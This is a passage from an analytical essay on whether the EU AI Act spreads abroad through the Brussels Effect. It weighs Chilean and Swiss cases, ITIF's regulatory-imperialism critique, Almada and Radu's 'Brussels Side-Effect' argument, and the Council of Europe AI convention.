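Few governments have copied the EU's approach to general-purpose models. Only the EU and South Korea have binding laws that require developers to evaluate these models. Outside Korea, legislators who drew on the Act adopted its high-risk category but not its separate class of general-purpose models. This is a problem for the optimists, whose best case for a de facto effect is general-purpose models. Even if developers apply the EU's rules worldwide, foreign governments have shown little interest in requiring them to.

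Chile has come closest to copying the Act. One of two Chilean experts whom Schwab and colleagues consulted described the government's revised bill as "closely modeled on the EU AI Act". Universities, companies and civil society groups opposed the bill at public hearings, and the administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported it. Both experts expected it to go no further in its present form. Chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI, but they do so because of a recommendation on AI transparency from Chile's consumer agency, not because of European influence.

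Switzerland has no AI statute. Expert reviewers told Schwab and colleagues that the country relies instead on the Act's reach over foreign companies. Swiss firms that sell to the EU must comply anyway, so the government sees less need to legislate. The Act's legal force abroad can therefore make a neighbour less likely to copy it, an effect that Bradford's theory does not anticipate.

The survey is a limited test of the Brussels Effect. It maps rules on general-purpose AI and does not measure copying, so a country could imitate the Act's rules on hiring software without appearing in the counts. Schwab and colleagues also based their categories partly on the Act, which they acknowledge favours the EU in any comparison of coverage. Despite this bias, they found very little binding law that resembles the European model.

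### Two versions of the imperialism charge

Some critics would welcome this record, because they think poorer countries should not copy the Act at all. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South*, published in January 2026, makes a version of the regulatory imperialism charge that stresses economic costs. Its publisher, the Center for Data Innovation, is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours light regulation of technology and is partly funded by large technology companies.

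ITIF argues that countries adopt EU rules under economic pressure and that this hurts them in three ways. Local firms spend money on compliance that they could have spent on new products. Governments with few specialists have to staff new regulators. Established Western companies, which already comply, gain an advantage over local competitors. ITIF recommends flexible rules and regional cooperation instead.

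Its most striking figures come from ITIF's own 2021 study, which estimates that restrictions on data flows cut economic output by 9.1 percent in South Africa and 7.8 percent in Indonesia between 2013 and 2018. The GDPR began to apply only in May 2018, so if the estimates are right, copies of it caused almost none of these losses. The report also cites a 2024 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, which found that European firms under the GDPR stored 26 percent less data and processed 15 percent less than American firms. Those figures may be a warning to countries considering a similar law, but they don't measure what happened in any country that passed one. The report's account of what large platforms do for poorer economies relies partly on the platforms' own numbers, such as the R$153 billion of economic activity in Brazil that a Google publication credits to the company's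 services.

The evidence on regulators is more persuasive. Kenya's data protection authority reported that it lacked 76 percent of the resources it needed for its 2022–2025 plan. In 2022 Cape Verde's authority approved more than 1,300 international data transfers and imposed no fines. A country that copied the AI Act could easily have the same problems, since its regulator would need scarcer and more expensive skills.

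Scholars who write from the perspective of the Global South are more concerned with who makes the rules. Chinasa Okolo and Mubarak Raji, whose 2026 work Schwab and colleagues discuss, document how international AI governance sidelines the priorities of the countries where most people live. They see national and regional strategies as the most practical way to correct this. In their view, a rule can be unjust because the people it affects had no say in it, even if it does not harm their economy.

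The negotiations over the Council of Europe's AI convention are an example of this exclusion. Eleven states from outside the organisation took part, of which five were Latin American and the rest were wealthy members of the OECD. No state from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia negotiated. Ghana and Cameroon joined the responsible committee as observers in 2025, after the text was final. The Council of Europe is separate from the EU, but the EU negotiated there as a bloc with the stated aim of keeping the convention in line with the AI Act.

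Another objection is that the Act may not suit the countries that copy it. Almada cites Cecil Abungu's work on algorithmic discrimination in developing countries to argue that a state can copy the Act's wording and still lack the means to enforce it.

The two versions of the charge differ on what poorer countries would do if Europe left them alone. ITIF writes that they "naturally adopt less-stringent regulations". Yet Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding bills in the survey, while richer countries such as Japan and Singapore prefer voluntary guidance. None of the four bills has become law, and Chile's follows the European text closely, so they are weak evidence of what policy these countries would choose independently. But they do count against the assumption that sovereignty would lead to light regulation. A Kenyan legislator who wants strict rules for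 foreign AI companies could accept the argument about exclusion and still reject ITIF's advice.

### Does the EU pressure countries to copy the Act?

ITIF bases much of its argument that the Brussels Effect is coercive on the GDPR's adequacy decisions. The European Commission decides whether a country's law gives personal data protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. If it does, personal data can flow there from Europe without further safeguards. If not, companies generally need approved contract clauses or internal rules that a European regulator has signed off, which can take years. ITIF cites a study that found digital trade rose by up to 14 percent in countries with a favourable decision.

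The Commission alone judges whether a country has matched EU law closely enough. Japan had to adopt supplementary rules for Europeans' data before it qualified. Of the sixteen decisions in operation in mid-2025, only two, for Argentina and Uruguay, covered countries that ITIF places in the Global South. ITIF complains that India, Kenya, Brazil and South Africa passed GDPR-style laws and got nothing in return. Brazil is a poor example, because ITIF's own endnotes record that a Commission official said a deal was close in March 2025, and the Commission published a draft decision in Brazil's favour that September.

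The AI Act does not give the Commission power to exempt foreign firms because their country's law resembles Europe's. A developer in Nairobi that sells a hiring system to a French employer must meet the same requirements whether or not Kenya has copied the Act. The nearest provision to such an exemption is Article 39, which lets competent testing bodies in a foreign country certify products for the EU market if that country has negotiated an agreement with the Union. This could save exporters some trouble, and it does not require the country to pass an AI law of its own.

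The EU could still use trade and aid to press other countries to adopt similar laws. Almada expects it to put AI clauses into future trade agreements, as it already does for data protection, and the EU supported Kenya's data protection bill before presenting it as a model. ITIF suggests that European trade and investment probably encouraged countries to imitate EU digital rules, but it cites no case in which the EU made either conditional on an AI law. It also reports that India and South Africa have declined to follow the Act, partly because conformity with the EU "is no longer essential". If governments can refuse this easily, "imperialism" is the wrong word for the Act's influence on their laws so far.

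### Borrowing by choice

Bradford's 2020 book discusses the imperialism charge, and her theory implies a reply to it. Companies extend EU rules abroad because it suits them, no company has to sell in Europe, and no treaty obliges foreign parliaments to adopt the rules. For the AI Act, this answers the accusation of force reasonably well, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint that people outside the EU have no say in the rules. If a company chooses to apply European rules to its customers in Mumbai, Indian voters have had no more say than if the EU had forced it to.

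When a parliament borrows from the Act, its own voters can hold it responsible, and it can change what it borrows. Brazil added payment for rights holders, and South Korea removed the bans and nearly all of the fines. Scholars of Brazil's platform rules have argued that European law served there mainly as symbolic proof that a government could regulate large technology companies strictly, while Brazilian legislators took a somewhat different path.

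Almada also gives a practical reason for copying the Act. Few countries have the experts to assess the risks of advanced AI, so a government might follow the Act to benefit from work that European regulators do anyway. If the AI Office makes a developer fix a dangerous model, users in Nairobi may get the safer version too. The benefit depends on both places using the same product. European regulators are unlikely to examine a credit-scoring system that a Kenyan firm builds for Kenyan borrowers. Kenya would need its own regulator for that, and the AI commissioner proposed in its 2026 bill does not yet exist.

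## The Brussels Side-Effect argument

Even a country with a capable regulator might gain less than it expects from copying the AI Act. In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) argue that the Act protects fundamental rights, democracy and the rule of law poorly because the EU chose to regulate AI as a product. They argue that if the Act's rules spread abroad, this weakness would spread too.

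### How a law about rights became a law about products

The EU can pass laws only where its member states have given it the power. They have given it no general power to legislate on fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights does not create one. A few parts of the Act, on police uses such as live facial recognition, are based on the EU's power over data protection. The rest is based on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the EU align national laws to build a single market. A law passed under Article 114 has to serve that purpose, though the EU's Court of Justice interprets the requirement generously.

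The EU could have regulated AI in many ways, and Almada and Radu call its choice of product-safety regulation reasoned. Officials knew this approach well, and it might avoid the GDPR's enforcement problems. But the drafters had to fit rights into a system designed for checking goods.

Article 114 does not rule out individual rights, however. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the same legal basis and lets users contest the removal of their posts. The treaty requires the AI Act to serve the single market, but the EU could probably add to the few rights the Act gives individuals without changing its treaties.

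### What the risk formula misses

Product-safety law measures a risk by the likelihood and severity of a harm. Almada and Radu describe this as multiplying the two, while Article 3(2) of the Act defines risk more loosely as a "combination" of them. This approach works well for a machine with an exposed blade, because the manufacturer can count injuries and rank them. Almada and Radu argue that it works badly for unquantifiable harms to rights and for small harms that add up.

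In an invented example of how small harms can add up, ten employers each receive applications from the same 10,000 qualified people. In one version, the employers use ten unrelated hiring tools, each of which wrongly rejects 2 percent of applicants at random. In the other, they all use the same tool, which wrongly rejects the same 2 percent every time because it misreads long gaps in a work history.

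| All figures invented | Ten unrelated tools | One shared tool |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections at each employer | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong rejections in total | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| People wrongly rejected at least once | About 1,830 | 200 |
| People wrongly rejected by all ten employers | Almost certainly none | 200 |

If each wrong rejection counts as one unit of harm, the risk per application is 0.02 in both cases, and no employer could distinguish the two cases using its own records. But the shared tool has shut 200 people out of every job, which is a far more serious harm than losing one application.

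A provider that supplies the same tool to all ten employers could include this harm in the formula by treating exclusion from all ten jobs as a separate event, with a likelihood of 2 percent and a high severity. The Act also requires the provider to examine its data for bias, which might reveal the problem if the people with gaps were mostly women or disabled people. But if the employers bought from different vendors whose tools made the same mistake, no single company would have the figures. The main difficulty with cumulative harm is therefore deciding what to count and who has to count it, rather than doing the calculation.

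Harms that are hard to quantify are a deeper problem. A job candidate interviewed only by software may object to that treatment even if the score is accurate. Applying rights law also involves judgements that cannot be reduced to a risk score. The legal scholar Stoyanova (2025) points out in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that an interference with private life violates a right only if it is disproportionate, which depends heavily on context.

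### Who decides what a right requires

The Act states its requirements for high-risk systems in general terms. A system must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and the provider has to decide what that means for its software. Discrimination is harder to specify because EU law allows an employer to use a practice that disadvantages a group if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A provider might reduce this to a rule that no group's selection rate may fall below 80 percent of another's. This would be easy to test, but unlawful practices could pass and lawful ones could fail.

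Almada and Radu add that large systems are slow to change, so a provider's mistaken reading of the law could stay in its software for years. Harmonised standards could give providers better guidance, but the bodies that write them are private or nearly so, work in technical language, and seldom open their meetings to the public. Almada and Radu doubt that such bodies have the legitimacy to decide what a fundamental right requires.

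Inside the EU, discrimination and data protection laws limit the damage. An employer cannot defend itself against a discrimination claim by showing that its hiring tool follows a harmonised standard. A country that copied the Act without having similar laws would lack this protection.

### How weakness affects the Act's spread

First, these limits make the Act less attractive as a single world standard. Bradford's stringency condition fails wherever a country protects rights directly and requires more of providers than the Act does. Almada and Radu cite the individual rights in Brazil's bill and China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which the Act largely leaves unregulated.

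Providers can also avoid the high-risk rules while staying in the European market. Under Article 6(3), which *The Brussels Side-Effect* cites by its draft number, 6(2a), a system on the high-risk list is exempt if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider makes this assessment itself and must document it, but needs no outside approval. Stoyanova finds the test ambiguous. An asylum decision can seriously harm the applicant, but the test is whether the software assisting the official poses a significant risk in its own right. A system that performs only a "narrow procedural task" or prepares material for a human assessment may qualify for the exemption. A system that profiles people never qualifies, so most tools that score job applicants could not use the exemption.

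For these reasons, Almada and Radu expect only a limited Brussels Effect, as did Engler, and Siegmann and Anderljung, before them. They think it is most likely for general-purpose models and high-risk systems, partly because so many products share the same underlying models. Almada has since become more doubtful, and in a chapter drafted in January 2025 expected the Act to have "a limited reach as a global standard", which would also limit the harm a side effect could do.

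Where the rules do spread, they risk creating misplaced trust. The EU has a reputation for strict regulation, so companies, their customers and the public may assume that a system that conforms to EU standards must respect people's rights. Developers with a long list of technical requirements to meet will then give less attention to harms the list doesn't cover, and may discover them only after people have suffered them.

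Almada and Radu think the AI Act's weaknesses are more likely to spread through companies than through legislation. A company that adopts EU standards worldwide takes them as they are, but a parliament can add rights to the rules it copies, as Brazil's bill does, because few countries share the limits on the EU's powers. A government with few technical experts might still leave the difficult decisions to the EU and copy the weaknesses too.

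The argument also complicates Bradford's theory, which presents the Brussels Effect as an alternative to a race to the bottom, in which countries compete by lowering their standards. If the side effect is real, a strict law can spread while the values behind it lose influence. Almada and Radu therefore want researchers to distinguish the spread of a law's text from the spread of its aims. Siegmann and Anderljung had concluded more mildly in 2022 that the design of the EU's regime mattered to the whole world if the regime was likely to spread.

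### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI treaty might have supplied the protection that the Act lacks. The Council of Europe has 46 member states, including all 27 EU members, and its purpose is to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law rather than to build a single market. The treaty's December 2023 draft set out principles such as equality, privacy and accountability for all the AI systems it covered, whereas the AI Act places few or no obligations on most systems.

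The negotiators also had a draft method, HUDERIA, for assessing impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was meant to help developers and users of AI identify sensitive settings, assess the likely effects on people there, provide remedies and keep monitoring the system. In the hiring example, an assessor would consider who might lose access to work before choosing technical tests. The final treaty does not mention HUDERIA, which the negotiating committee adopted separately in November 2024 as non-binding guidance.

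Almada and Radu feared that the EU would use the treaty as another way to spread the AI Act. The European Commission's *Annex to the Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2022) proposed that the treaty be "fully compatible" with the Act, take a risk-based approach and recognise the role of standards and certification. The Council of the European Union authorised the talks that November in *Council Decision (EU) 2022/2349* (2022), explaining that the treaty overlapped heavily with the proposed Act and that the EU had to protect the integrity of its own law.

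In its proposal, the Commission also sought to keep states free to offer wider protection than the treaty required and to have clear rules for private as well as public bodies. These aims fit the Brussels Side-Effect argument less well.

The negotiators did weaken the treaty, but there is little evidence that they did so by copying the Act. According to Stoyanova, the first draft, from June 2022, applied directly to private companies and gave people affected by AI the right to see relevant records and to have a human review a decision. The negotiators had removed both features by July 2023. Even earlier, they had dropped the first draft's system of risk levels, which was similar to the Act's. The final text also has no provision on certifying AI systems.

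States' negotiating positions remain confidential, so outsiders cannot be sure who wanted which change. Civil society groups blamed the involvement of countries such as the United States for diluting the safeguards. Some of the vagueness also goes back to December 2020, four months before the Commission proposed the AI Act, when a feasibility study proposed a looser framework treaty as one option, partly because more states might sign it.

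The risk formula is one resemblance that did survive. The final text, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature on 5 September 2024, requires states to adjust their measures to the "severity and probability" of adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The July 2023 draft, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), has similar wording. A human rights treaty can evidently use the same two measures as product-safety law, so using a risk formula does not by itself make rights a product-safety matter.

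### What the treaty requires and who has joined

The treaty binds states, which must carry it out through their own laws and policies. They have to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights and protect democratic processes. They must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, consider whether to ban certain uses, and set up independent oversight. People affected by a system that could seriously harm their rights must be able to complain to an authority and get enough information to contest a decision. The treaty creates no new human rights, and its general duty to provide remedies covers only the remedies that a state's existing international obligations require.

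The treaty's rules are looser for private companies than for public authorities. A state must apply the treaty to its own authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, it can either apply the same principles or take "other appropriate measures", which may include voluntary ones, according to the official explanatory report. Norway chose to apply the principles, and Ukraine chose other measures. The treaty does not cover national defence, and states do not have to apply it to activities that protect national security.

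The treaty had 21 signatories by late October 2026, including the EU, the UK, Ukraine, Japan, Canada and the United States, according to the Dutch government's register of its parties, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Only the EU has ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and then a waiting period of at least three months, so it cannot take effect before February 2027.

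EU countries are unlikely to supply the missing ratifications. The July 2025 draft of the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision on the conclusion, on behalf of the European Union* (2025) said that only the Union should become a party, but left open a way for member states to join if the EU did not get 27 votes in the treaty's governing conference. Unless member states join, the three ratifications must come from the 19 Council of Europe members outside the EU.

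Almada and Radu's concern looks most justified in how the EU plans to implement the treaty. The same draft decision says that the EU will do so "exclusively" through the AI Act and other relevant EU law. When it ratified the treaty, the EU declared that it would apply the treaty's principles to private companies through the Act. The treaty will therefore add no separate set of AI rights within the EU. But the other relevant laws include those on discrimination and data protection, and Article 22 of the treaty leaves every party free to give wider protection, so the treaty would not stop the EU from strengthening the AI Act later.

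### Weaker than what?

Whether rights would have "weaker protection" depends on what the Act is compared with. If a country with no AI law copies the Act, its citizens probably gain some protection, even if it falls short of the EU's stated values. They lose protection only if the Act replaces something better, such as a stronger bill that the government would otherwise have passed. Almada and Radu give good reasons to think the Act falls short of its own aims, but their prediction of a "global weakening" also requires evidence that it displaces better protection. The treaty negotiations, their most developed example, do not clearly provide that evidence.

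The article is conceptual and measures none of the effects it predicts. One could test its main mechanism by checking whether developers that follow EU standards do less work on rights than similar developers that don't, but nobody can run this test properly until the high-risk duties apply. The Thomson Reuters Foundation found that even the companies most engaged with the Act seldom assess possible harm to employees' rights. This finding is consistent with the side effect, but without a matched group of companies that ignore the Act, it cannot show that the Act made companies less careful.

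Direct replies to the article are hard to find. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* cites Almada and Radu for a different point, that the EU moved ahead of international efforts such as the Council of Europe treaty. It uses this point to help explain why so few governments have copied the Act. Crum offers a rival account. He thinks the Act's influence resembles experimentalist governance, in which different authorities try their own solutions to a shared problem and revise them as they learn from one another. This leaves less room for a side effect, because governments that treat the Act as one experiment among several are less likely to repeat its mistakes.

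The final Act also contains more provisions on rights than the article suggests. Article 27 requires some organisations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use a high-risk system. Article 85 lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a market surveillance authority. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation when a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them. Almada and Radu do not discuss these provisions in their account of the Act's limits, although all three were in the early 2024 draft they used, under different article numbers.

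These provisions would help the 200 rejected applicants only modestly. Article 27 mainly covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or life and health insurance, so it would not require an ordinary private employer to assess anything. An applicant could complain under Article 85, but the Act does not guarantee a decision or compensation. Under Article 86, an applicant could learn how the tool influenced one employer's decision, but might have to ask all ten employers to discover the pattern.

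The three provisions also depend on people and institutions outside the company that develops the system. The organisation using the system carries out the assessment and gives the explanation, and a public authority receives the complaint. If a vendor sells its EU-compliant hiring tool in Mumbai, the technical documentation and bias tests can go with it, but applicants there gain no right to an explanation and no authority to complain to. Only a legislature can give people outside Europe these rights. The Act's rights provisions therefore weaken Almada and Radu's criticism of the law within Europe while supporting their view that companies will spread mostly its product-safety requirements.
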